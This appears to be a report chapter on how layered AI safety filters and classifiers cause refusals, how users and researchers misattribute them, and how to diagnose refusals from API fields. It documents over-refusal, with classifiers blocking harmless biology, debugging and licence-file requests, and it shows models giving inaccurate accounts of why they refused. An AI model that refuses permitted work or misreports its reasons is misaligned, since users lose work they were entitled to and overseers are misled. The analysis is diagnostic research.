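NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes checks that run on streamed text in chunks, which are 200 tokens (word fragments) long in the sample settings. When a check blocks a chunk, the system returns an error that contains that check's name, but not the names of any others that would have blocked a later chunk. Traefik's gateway waits for the complete answer if the customer has set up output checks, so users lose live streaming but each check receives the whole text.

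### Undisclosed orders

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic don't disclose the order of some of their filters. Microsoft, for example, doesn't say which of its classifiers runs first or whether they run together. AWS runs a guardrail's input rules in parallel, but doesn't explain in its overview whether a block by one rule cancels the remaining checks.

Google gives one code for why an answer stopped. If an answer copied a web page and also contained someone's passport details, the code could be for recitation or for sensitive personal information, and Google publishes no rule for choosing between them. Google hides less among its four adjustable categories. When one of them blocks an answer, it returns scores for all four, so a developer can check whether another category came close.

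Anthropic launched Fable 5 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It did not give their order. It also planned to offer some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. If one of those researchers asked for code to analyse a virus, the cybersecurity classifier might block the request, and it might have flagged the same request even when the biology and chemistry classifiers were in place.

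### Combined false positives

A harmless request gets an answer only if every filter passes it, so each additional filter can only raise the number of false positives. Let f be the share of harmless requests that one filter wrongly blocks. It passes the remaining 1 − f. If the filters make their mistakes independently, multiplying these shares gives the proportion that gets through all of them, and the combined false-positive rate is

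**1 − Π(1 − f)**

where Π means the product over all the filters. Ten filters that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block 9.6%. The total is slightly below 10% because some requests trigger more than one filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a model with input and output filters, and finds that they wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The rates in that example are assumptions, not measurements.

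Filters often block the same harmless requests, and this overlap lowers the combined rate of mistaken refusals. That rate lies between the strictest filter's rate, if all the filters block the same harmless requests, and the sum of the individual rates, if no two filters block the same one.

Suppose all 1,000 prompts in the opening example were harmless. The copyright filter's false-positive rate would be 4% and the violence filter's 5%. If the filters were independent, both would block the same 2 prompts, and together they would block 88. With 30 shared prompts, they block 60. The overlap prevents 28 refusals but raises the number of overdetermined refusals from 2 to 30. Heavy overlap between filters therefore inconveniences users less but makes refusals harder to diagnose.

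Some evidence suggests that layers err together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an earlier test of seven defences on one model. Errors were positively correlated in all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Much of this correlation disappeared when they grouped prompts by difficulty, which suggests that some prompts are hard for every layer. However, the errors in that test were missed attacks, and false positives may not follow the same pattern.

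*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts. The rate was 8% with either of two simple text filters, 26% with a classifier model, and 39% with an added prompt that primed the model to refuse. These rates include refusals by either the safeguard or the model. The two text filters blocked none of the harmless prompts, so the model itself made all the refusals in the 8%.

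Putting such figures directly into the formula counts the model's refusals several times. For the two text filters, the formula gives 15%, although the actual rate with both would still be only 8%. The calculation should include the model once, as a separate layer, and each filter's rate should cover only what that filter blocks.

The formula also holds only if each filter can block a request by itself. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's weighted cascade, where a low score from the classifier can cancel a high one from the probe.

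### A filter that masked a model's refusals

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with and without a filter called Jev. Jev is a model that answers a question set by the developer with a probability, in this case whether a text is harmful.

They used 970 prompts. Of these, 520 were harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench. The other 450 came from XSTest, which pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones to reveal needless refusals. They compared three configurations:

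- **No filter.** Every prompt goes to the model.
- **Request filter.** Jev blocks any prompt that it scores at 0.5 or higher.
- **Tiered filter.** Jev blocks prompts that score 0.9 or higher and passes those below 0.3. For the rest, the model writes an answer, and Jev reviews the answer without the question. It blocks answers that score 0.5 or higher.

The researchers generated one answer per prompt and reused it in all three configurations, so the model's behaviour was identical throughout.

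| Outcome | No filter | Request filter | Tiered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **720 harmful prompts** | | | |
| Filter blocked the request | – | 698 | 661 |
| Model refused | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Filter blocked the answer | – | – | 7 |
| Answered | 527 | 17 | 40 |
| **250 safe prompts** | | | |
| Filter blocked the request | – | 24 | 1 |
| Model refused | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter blocked the answer | – | – | 6 |
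| Answered | 247 | 223 | 240 |

Without a filter, the model refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts. With the request filter on, it refused only 5, because the filter blocked the other 188 before they reached the model. An evaluator with only the request-filter results would conclude that the model refuses 0.7% of harmful requests, when it refuses 26.8% without the filter.

Counting only the prompts that reached the model gives a better estimate here. The model received 22 harmful prompts and refused 5, or 23%. But these were the harmful prompts Jev had scored lowest, so they weren't a fair sample. With so few prompts, the close match could also be luck.

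The filter's contribution is also easy to overstate. It blocked 698 of the 703 harmful prompts that were refused, but 188 of those would have been refused without it, so adding the filter stopped 510 answers.

The filter raised refusals of safe prompts from 3 to 27 out of 250. None of the 24 prompts it blocked were among the 3 the model refused, so the model would have answered all 24 without the filter. The filter therefore hid nearly all the model's refusals of harmful prompts but none of its refusals of safe ones.

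Under the tiered filter, some blocks moved from the request to the answer, and others disappeared. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the request filter blocked it, but the model's answer scored 0.03 and passed the output review. The request filter also blocked a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo, and the output review blocked the answer. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show passed the request filter, but the output review blocked the answer. Jev reviewed answers without the questions, so it may not have detected that the subject was a sport or a show.

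Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, seven to harmful prompts and six to safe ones. Without the review, the tiered filter would have let through 47 answers to harmful prompts instead of 40, and refused 4 safe prompts instead of 10.

The output review adds little beyond what a better threshold can achieve. Raising the request filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 gave the same 4.0% refusal rate on safe prompts as the tiered filter, while letting through fewer answers to harmful ones (4.6% against 5.6%). After the researchers tuned the tiered filter as well, it got down to 3.9%. That small advantage disappeared when they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best tiered setting then used no output review, and the two filters performed equally well.

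*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much a filter's share of refusals can depend on the test. It separated refusals by a guardrail from refusals by the model behind it. The guardrail produced none of the refusals when an attack arrived through a channel it didn't check, 41–45% when it checked the attacker's text, and 99% when evaluators gave it the underlying request directly. The paper criticizes published safety rates for guarded systems for usually omitting this split. Even the split doesn't show which requests the model would have refused without the guardrail. Jev also produced 99% of the refusals of harmful prompts, but the model would have refused more than a quarter of those prompts anyway.

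Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results come from one small model and a filter that blocked almost every harmful prompt. A less strict filter would mask fewer of a model's refusals, while a model that refused more often would have more refusals to mask.

The researchers also detected refusals by searching answers for 14 stock phrases. Of the model's three answers to safe prompts that this search labeled as refusals, one was actually a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties. One researcher also read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. Such errors make the model's true refusal rate uncertain, but they can't explain the fall from 193 refusals to 5, because each answer kept the same label in every configuration.

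## How users and researchers blame the wrong cause

Most people who get a refusal have no log to check. They see a short message, an empty reply or a worse answer than they got last week, and they infer the cause from what they already believe about the company. They can be wrong about which layer refused, which rule and category it applied, which company was responsible, and which part of the conversation triggered it.

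### Blaming the model for a filter

In July 2026 many users complained that Anthropic had "nerfed", or weakened, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government put export controls on it, after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

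The day before, Anthropic had publicly explained much of what users were about to notice. The new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would get a notice.

BridgeBench, a coding benchmark run by the company BridgeMind, gave Fable 5 a zero on nine of the 12 debugging tasks in TypeScript because the service had diverted those nine to another model. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, which seemed to confirm the complaints.

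The zeros are enough to explain the fall. Suppose the 12 tasks counted equally and Fable 5 did as well as before on the three it still answered. Its score would have been 86.2 × 3/12, or about 21.6. The real scoring must differ a little from this, because the actual score was above 25, the most that three answers out of 12 could earn. Even so, the result doesn't show that the model itself got worse.

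Voters on the site Arena compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, so they can't mark a model down because of its reputation. On 2 July, AINews (2026), a daily digest of AI news, reported Arena's early comparison of votes from before and after the suspension. Fable 5's scores looked mostly consistent for text, documents, vision and code.

That comparison came about a day after the model's return, so it can't have included many new votes. Arena also averages over whatever people choose to ask, which can hide a large loss on one kind of task. If 2% of votes involved debugging requests that now went to Opus 4.8, and the share of those votes that Fable 5 won fell from 60% to 50%, its overall share would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. A new filter that catches debugging requests would therefore produce both the BridgeBench and the Arena results.

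Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores for code, vision, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Anyone who compared the leaderboard on 11 July with the one on 13 July could have mistaken the effect of the recalculation for a change in the model or its filters.

The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, later summed up the episode as "Caged, not nerfed," meaning that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were the same, but a classifier was "quietly" passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. "Quietly" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, but it fits what some testers saw. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded each switch in a separate log event rather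 than in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Through the API, a flag from the same classifier produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on fallback.

Other tests point to the same cause. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a drop of about 10 points on software work, nearly all of it in debugging, and no real change on professional-services tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. They found that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task that read like a penetration-test report (the findings of an authorised attack on a system), while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every finding. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs overall, against 58 for Fable 5.1, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain three failures on one task. The wording probably set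 off a cybersecurity classifier.

The users who complained were right that the service had become worse. Someone who used Fable 5 mainly for debugging did get worse results in July than in June. But these users misidentified the cause, which matters because the remedy depends on it. Rewording a request can get it past an oversensitive classifier, but it can't restore an ability that a model has lost.

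Not everyone made this mistake. AINews noted that even critics of Anthropic's rerouting distinguished it from the quality of the model, and that Theo, a software developer, had suggested that fallback might explain some of the benchmark drops. By September, according to paddo, Anthropic had published results for Fable 5.1 next to those for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, and a footnote attributed a 5.1-point gap on one coding test to the cybersecurity safeguards.

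People can also give a model credit that belongs to other parts of the service. A widely discussed Reddit post in the same AINews issue argued that comparing commercial models with downloadable ones is unfair, because a commercial API may add hidden instructions, search or a second model that checks the answer. The post offered no inside evidence that any particular company does this, but its argument applies to every test run through an API, since the tester measures the whole service.

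### Taking a false positive for a policy

When a filter blocks something harmless, users often conclude that the company forbids the subject, and the refusal rarely contains anything to correct them. The AI company Caura.ai reported in *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) that it asked Fable 5 how to make a bioweapon and then asked it the difference between DNA and RNA. Both requests produced a blank answer with the same reason code. A student who saw only the second result could reasonably think that Anthropic considers school biology dangerous.

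Caura.ai blamed the classifier, calling it "too paranoid to explain cell division". That is closer to the truth, but it mistakes a choice for a malfunction. Anthropic has explained that it blocked biology broadly, even though this would inconvenience harmless users, because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. The company had no objection to explaining DNA but knew its filter would block such questions, so "Anthropic forbids this" and "the filter is broken" were both poor explanations.

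Anthropic acknowledges that its deliberate safety margin looks to users like the model refusing reasonable requests. Users don't see the classifier or the decision about where to set its threshold.

An older case shows how quickly people build theories around an unexplained block. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". It would stop partway through its answer, and an error message would replace the text. Some users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had got his name removed. Others thought the block involved a theatre historian called David Mayer, who had run into trouble because a wanted Chechen militant had used the same name. Still others thought someone had used the European right to be forgotten, which lets people ask companies to erase personal data.

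OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to print it. Several other names still stopped the chatbot, as the journalist Benj Edwards (2024) described in *Certain Names Make ChatGPT Grind to a Halt, and We Know Why*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another belonged to Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation. Edwards concluded that OpenAI had added a filter for particular names, probably in response to complaints like these.

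The theorists were therefore only partly right. OpenAI did block some names deliberately, but David Mayer was on the list by mistake. People who called the whole affair a glitch made the opposite mistake, because they applied OpenAI's explanation for that one name to all of them.

Users who suspect a deliberate policy are sometimes right. Anthropic's silent safeguard of June 2026 was the kind of hidden weakening that users often allege, and the company announced it three weeks before Fable 5's return. Users who thought in July that Anthropic might have weakened the model had a recent reason to think so, even though the evidence on debugging points to the classifier.

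### Naming the wrong category

Even a user who correctly works out that a filter acted can blame the wrong cause by looking for an offending subject in the request, because filters also react to form. For example, the weapons filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 can mistake version labels in code for a disguised message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* lists other accidental triggers, including long system prompts full of conditions and text in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits).

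A programmer whose request contains such a string is unlikely to guess the category. The text has nothing to do with weapons, so the programmer may suspect a rule about hacking, or about whatever the program does. The page suggests sending the request to the older Claude Sonnet 4, which has different safety measures. If Sonnet 4 answers, the programmer may wrongly conclude that Sonnet 4.5 is the more cautious model, when a separate filter may have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from answering.

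A block triggered by copying can also look like a safety block. Programmers have reported that Claude Code stopped with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" when they asked it to add standard files to a project, such as an open-source licence or the Contributor Covenant, a popular code of conduct. The Covenant lists forbidden behaviour, including harassment and unwelcome sexual attention, so users could easily assume that a filter reacted to those words.

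That explanation doesn't work for the licences, which contain no such language. The blocked files are all widely copied texts that the model would have to reproduce word for word, which suggests that a check for copied text blocked them. The evidence is circumstantial, since the error message doesn't include a category and the copyright check that Anthropic documents applies to input. If this explanation is right, the block is an odd false positive, because the publishers of these texts want people to copy them.

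The most serious mistakes about which type of content caused a block involve child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google returns a code for prohibited content that its documentation describes as "usually CSAM", and developers have reported receiving it for benign requests. A developer may overlook the word "usually" and build an app that treats the code as proof. The app could then suspend an innocent user or record a false accusation of a grave crime.

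When abuse material is rare, most flags may be false, as in Amazon's scan of training data. If a translation app for novels receives the code, an error or an unrelated rule may be a much more likely cause than the code's description suggests.

### Blaming the developer for the host

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers both an app and weights that anyone can download, which makes it unusually easy to tell the effects of a service's filters from those of the model's training. In January 2025, users of the app asked its model R1 about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Sometimes R1 began a detailed answer, which the app then replaced with a canned refusal and a suggestion to change the subject.

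In *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (*Wired*, 2025), Zeyi Yang compared R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the American host Together AI, and on one of the magazine's own computers. Running R1 outside the app removed the most obvious censorship but not all of it, because DeepSeek had also trained the model to avoid some subjects or repeat the Chinese government's position on them.

The comparison shows that R1 could write about Tiananmen and that the downloaded model was also censored. Someone who had used only the app might miss the first fact, even though R1 had just been writing about Tiananmen, or might see the app erase an answer and assume that all the censorship was in the app. For some of the app's refusals, the app and the model may each have been enough to cause the refusal, in which case leaving the app would change only the wording.

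Users of other hosts may not know which model they have reached. The AINews issue summarises a Reddit post by a team that was shutting down its appointment-booking assistant for private clinics. The team had tried models from several developers, at first through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. It had problems with empty responses, badly formatted data and cancelled appointments. The team estimated the assistant's success rate at about 95% and concluded that language models were too risky for this kind of work.

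Commenters blamed the team's software and its choice of host. They argued that a person should have had to confirm each cancellation, and that OpenRouter's routing could hide which weights had produced a response and how heavily the host had compressed them. They hadn't seen the system's logs, so they were also guessing. Still, an empty response can come from an outage, a host's filter or a developer's filter, and the team could not have told these apart by switching models while keeping the same intermediary.

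In a more extreme but disputed case, some users of Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may have blamed Moonshot's rules for refusals that came from Claude or from Anthropic's filters. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, reports that on 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some users' Kimi requests to Claude and displaying Claude's answers as Kimi's. China's foreign ministry called the September claims a smear. Moonshot had denied in July that it trained its models on Claude's answers, but that is a different accusation.

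### Blaming the latest message

Users tend to assume that their last message caused the refusal. But a passage from an hour ago is still part of the conversation and can block a request that consists only of "continue". Rewording the latest message doesn't remove that passage, so the next attempt fails too. After two or three failures, the user may decide that the service has banned the whole subject.

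When a request appears to violate Anthropic's usage policy, Claude Code has shown an error message suggesting that the user either edit the last message or start a new session. These fixes address different causes, since editing helps only if the last message is at fault. Anthropic's guidance for developers on streaming refusals is more specific. It says they should remove or rewrite the exchange that led to the refusal, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

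The trigger may also be something the user never typed. During the David Mayer episode, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside put the name in faint, barely legible lettering in an image of a math problem. Edwards reported that ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and that a user could easily have had no idea why. Such a user would probably have blamed the math problem.

### How people explain moderation and refusals

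Researchers studied this kind of guesswork on social media long before chatbots were common. They use the term "folk theories" for the informal beliefs people form from experience about how a system works. In *"I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to [Her]"*, Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users and showed them the posts that the ranking algorithm had left out of their feeds. Of the participants, 62.5% had not known the algorithm existed. Many had thought friends were choosing to hide posts from them.

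That result closely parallels blaming a model for what a filter did. The participants knew about their friends but not about the algorithm, so they held their friends responsible. A chatbot user sees one apparent speaker, so a canned refusal in the first person looks like the model's own. The study was small, however, and it concerned what Facebook showed people rather than what it removed.

*Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (Myers West, 2018) analysed a survey of 519 people who had experienced content moderation. Many didn't know why a platform had acted against them. Their theories included reports by hostile users and political bias at the company. The respondents had volunteered their accounts, so people with a grievance were probably overrepresented.

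Jhaver and colleagues (2019), in *"Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?"*, found participants in a better way, by identifying people whose posts moderators had removed from Reddit, and surveyed 907 of them. Of these, 37% did not understand why moderators had removed their post, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Even this survey could not establish how many people held a false theory, because someone who doesn't understand a removal may not have blamed the wrong cause, and someone who feels confident about an explanation may still be wrong.

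Research on chatbot refusals has mostly measured how users feel about them. In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, Wester and colleagues (2024) had participants rate several styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests that a model is technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that policy forbids. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than the alternatives, and they generally liked refusals that steered them towards something the model could do. The studies didn't test whether participants could tell which component had refused. A polite, well-explained canned refusal might score well on all these ratings and still leave the user wrongly blaming the model.

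Complaints can't be used to measure how often users blame the wrong cause for a refusal. People who guess correctly have little reason to post about it, while one vivid wrong theory can spread to thousands of people who never saw the refusal. Many posts about a "nerfed" model may therefore be repeating complaints about a few blocked requests. Complaints also leave out the refusals nobody posted about, including those where the user blamed the wrong cause and moved on.

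To measure how often users blame the wrong cause, researchers would need to know both what caused each refusal and what the user thought caused it. Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5 recorded the causes of more than 1,500 refusals but involved no users. The surveys collected people's beliefs, but the researchers had no access to the platforms' records. A company could collect both by asking a random sample of users, immediately after a refusal, what they thought caused it and comparing their answers with its logs.

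## Reading the evidence a refusal leaves

An API response contains fields that a chatbot's user never sees, and they often narrow down the cause of a refusal. A developer should check the status code first, then the reason code, the category, the name of the model that answered, and the number of output tokens. The refusal's wording should be checked last, because several layers can produce the same sentence.

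### Six fields in order

The status code shows whether the service treated the request as a success, but not whether the user got an answer. Anthropic reports a classifier block with status 200, the standard code for success, and lists a blocked request in a batch job as "succeeded". Microsoft reports a blocked prompt as error 400. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes getting this error for a routine product search in a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. A 400 alone doesn't establish a refusal, because a badly formed request can also cause one. In this case, the error also contained the code "content_filter", which confirmed the refusal.

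The reason code usually shows whether a filter stopped the answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values. The value `refusal` means a safety classifier intervened. The value `end_turn` means the model finished normally, so a refusal that Claude writes itself gets the same code as a good answer. The value `max_tokens` means the answer reached its length limit, which a reader could mistake for a filter's intervention. No reason code shows what the model would have written if a filter hadn't stopped it.

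The category identifies the policy area behind a block. It doesn't establish that the classifier was right or that no other filter would have blocked the same text.

If the model name differs from the one the developer requested, a substitute answered, so the answer isn't evidence of the requested model's ability. You can't tell from the name why the switch happened, though. An app's own retry code might change models after an overload, even if nothing was blocked.

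On Anthropic's API, a refusal with zero output tokens means the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, and a higher count means it acted partway through the answer. The count is hard to interpret without the reason code, because not every empty answer is a refusal. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes returns an empty answer of two or three tokens with the code "end_turn", typically after a tool result, because it treats its turn as complete. An evaluator who counts every empty answer as a refusal will wrongly include these.

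The wording is the weakest evidence. Three developers asked on Microsoft's forum why its platform kept returning "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", and they got different explanations:

- He (2026), in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"*, got the sentence even after typing "hi". Turning off web search got round the problem. A Microsoft moderator traced it to the system that manages content filters and mentioned a severity threshold of "high". That is normally the laxest setting, so it is hard to see how it could block a greeting.
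- Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, got it from GPT-4.1 for the name of a Japanese sweet, dorayaki, in one spelling but not in another. All the adjustable filters were off, and a moderator thought that the model itself was probably refusing.
- Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, got it for ordinary business requests such as booking medical appointments. One reply blamed a built-in safety layer, and a Microsoft moderator suggested that GPT-5.4 was stricter than earlier models. Moving the model to another region solved the problem, so the model's training alone probably wasn't the cause.

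The moderator's answer to Yoshioka is also doubtful. The response had the status "incomplete", which would be odd if the model had finished writing a refusal. The reason for that status might have settled the question, but Yoshioka's test program didn't print it.

Anthropic adds a short explanation to many of its classifier blocks but warns that this text can change, so a program should show it to the user and rely on the codes for everything else.

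### Google's codes for requests and outputs

Google's response gives a block reason if a filter blocks the request and a finish reason if something stops the output. Two of the codes can appear in either field, so a log should record the field as well as the code.

| Code | Reported for | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY | Outputs | An adjustable content filter blocked the answer | The category, which is in the scores |
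| RECITATION | Outputs | The citation filter detected possible copying | Whether copyright protects the text |
| SPII | Outputs | A fixed filter detected sensitive personal information | Which details, and whose |
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | Requests and outputs | A fixed filter flagged prohibited content | Whether it was CSAM, as it "usually" is |
| OTHER | Requests and outputs | The cause is outside Google's list | What the cause was |
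| Unspecified | Requests and outputs, under slightly different names | Google gave no reason | Everything about the cause |

When a recent Gemini model returns SAFETY, the developer should check the app's own settings first. The adjustable filters are off by default on these models, so someone must have turned them on.

Google returns no scores when the filters are off, so missing scores don't mean that the content was harmless. Another setting returns the scores without blocking anything, which would help with diagnosis, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

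The code OTHER can appear without any harmful content. In its entries for this code, Google notes that the API doesn't support every language, so a harmless question in an unsupported language might produce it. A refusal written by the model should come with the code STOP, which Google uses for any answer that reaches a natural end.

PROHIBITED_CONTENT has a narrower meaning when a customer uses Claude through Google, where it comes from Google's CSAM check on images. The response is in Google's format and lacks Anthropic's stop reason, so its structure alone shows that Google's filter acted. One of the two examples in Google's documentation misspells the code as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT". If the service also misspells it, a program that looks for the correct spelling will miss the block.

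### Anthropic's refusal categories

When a classifier stops Claude, the stop reason is "refusal" and a separate field gives the category. Anthropic lists five named categories and a null value. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when Claude has written nothing.

| Category | What the classifier flagged | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible help with malware or other cyber attacks | No |
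| bio | Possible help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |
| null | Nothing that fits a named category | No |

Anthropic says it charges in the categories where it measured low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026. A "cyber" block is therefore weaker evidence than a "bio" block that the user asked for something Anthropic objects to. But a low volume of false positives doesn't imply a low rate, since a category with few blocks will also have few mistaken ones. The strength of the evidence also depends on the date. When Anthropic was blocking almost all biology queries on Fable 5, a "bio" block showed little more than that the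 query was about biology.

A developer can trigger a "reasoning_extraction" refusal by telling the model to fill in a "reasoning" field in its output or to write in a scratchpad before it answers, so the refusal often has nothing to do with what the user asked. A history question could fail in such an app, and rewording it wouldn't help. Anthropic advises developers to change the app's prompt instead.

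The "frontier_llm" category enforces a commercial restriction in Anthropic's terms, which limit the use of Claude to develop competing models. It covers much the same subject as Anthropic's silent safeguard of June 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category.

A developer who receives the category "general_harms" can rule out the four more specific categories as the reported cause, but can't tell whether the classifier detected violence, harassment or something else.

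### Answers after a fallback

If the developer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, a substitute model can answer a blocked request within the same API call. The stop reason is then usually "end_turn", because the substitute finished normally. A program that counts refusals by stop reason will miss the block.

The first answer after a block contains a marker that gives the category and the names of both models. Later answers may not contain one, because for about an hour the API can send requests straight to the substitute. No model has refused those requests, so Anthropic adds no new marker.

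| Evidence | First answer after the block | Later answer sent straight to the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | Usually end_turn | Usually end_turn |
| Model name | The substitute | The substitute |
| Fallback marker | Present | Absent |
| List of attempts | The requested model, then the substitute | Only the substitute, labelled as a fallback |

A developer who searches only for markers will wrongly attribute the later answers to the requested model. Checking the model name and the list of attempts on every turn prevents this mistake.

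The same feature could mislead an evaluator who repeats a test. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its earlier text and applies the routing within the customer's organisation. If a colleague replays the same conversation within the hour, it may go straight to the substitute model, with no sign of a new block. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the requested model may start answering again at any point.

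If the substitute model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal with a suggested model to retry, even though the substitute might have answered. If every substitute also refuses, the API returns the last refusal, so its category may differ from that of the first model's refusal.

### Blocks with no category

*Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* (LaBossiere, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft's platform. In the post, dated 14 April 2026 and copied on a mirror of Microsoft's forum, the developer reports asking GPT-5.2 questions like "What does this company do?" and getting the usual "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The reason code was "content_filter", but the field for the filter results was null.

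With annotations turned on, Microsoft normally returns a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and states whether the filter blocked anything. Without these results, LaBossiere could tell that a filter was responsible but not which one.

Nothing in the response confirmed that the filter for protected text was responsible, though there were obvious reasons to suspect it. LaBossiere had briefly seen it block requests the day before, and had since set it to report matches without blocking them. An answer about a company could also easily repeat text from its website. A volunteer moderator blamed a second, built-in filter that customers can't adjust, but cited no documentation. The volunteer also suggested two useful checks: whether the new settings applied to the deployment in question, and whether the separate results for the prompt contained a category.

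Null has a more definite meaning in Anthropic's system. When a refusal fits no named category, both the category and the explanation are null. Anthropic describes this as a permanent value, so the category won't be filled in later. When the returned message isn't a refusal, the whole object that would contain the category is null. A spreadsheet with only a "category" column will show both cases as blank, so these refusals will look the same as ordinary answers.

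Developers should log a missing category as unknown. Guessing it from the prompt would build the user's theory into the data.

### The model's own explanation

A developer can also ask the model why it refused, but the model writes its explanation afterwards and may not have made the decision.

If a filter caused the refusal, the model may have no information about it. Google's filter, for example, gives the model no feedback, and a blocked request may never reach the model. When the user asks what went wrong, the model has only the conversation the app saved. If the app saved a canned refusal as the model's own message, the model may give a made-up reason for a sentence it didn't write. After a fallback to another model, the user may be asking the substitute about a request that a classifier blocked on the original model.

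Research on models' self-knowledge applies only to refusals that the model made itself. Even in those cases, the reason the model gives rarely identifies a rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined 3,200 responses from 16 models and found that most mainly justified their refusals on ethical grounds. The study classified these reasons but didn't test whether they were true. In 2% of cases, a safety filter had blocked the request, so there was no explanation to classify.

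*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a fresh conversation and compared the response with the prediction. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models were much less accurate on requests they refused only some of the time, scoring between 55.6% and 78.8%. These borderline refusals are often the ones people want explained. A model's confidence didn't always help either, since GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level. Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining one, because a model can predict that it will refuse without identifying which words or rule will be responsible.

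Models' descriptions of their general rules are less reliable. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 kinds of request and then checked whether their behaviour matched. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.25, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29, GPT-4.1 0.55 and o4-mini 0.80. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten such requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. o4-mini gave no usable policy for 13 of the 45 categories, including hate speech, where its entire answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't share that."

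Mittal's scores reflect Microsoft's filter as well as the models. Mittal reached all four models through Microsoft's cloud and counted the filter's blocks as refusals by the model. When Mittal sent o4-mini the question "How do I hunt down a human?", the filter blocked it before the model could answer. If a model's stated rules called for refusing such requests, the block counted as evidence that it followed them. Some of o4-mini's apparent consistency may therefore be due to the filter. The questionnaire may also have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would have.

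A model can also refuse text that it judges harmless when asked separately. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) asked models to label political texts as likely or unlikely to mobilise people. Three models refused 127 of the 618 items (20.6%) that they had labelled non-mobilising. Asking one of these models whether such a text was a call to action would not have explained its refusal.

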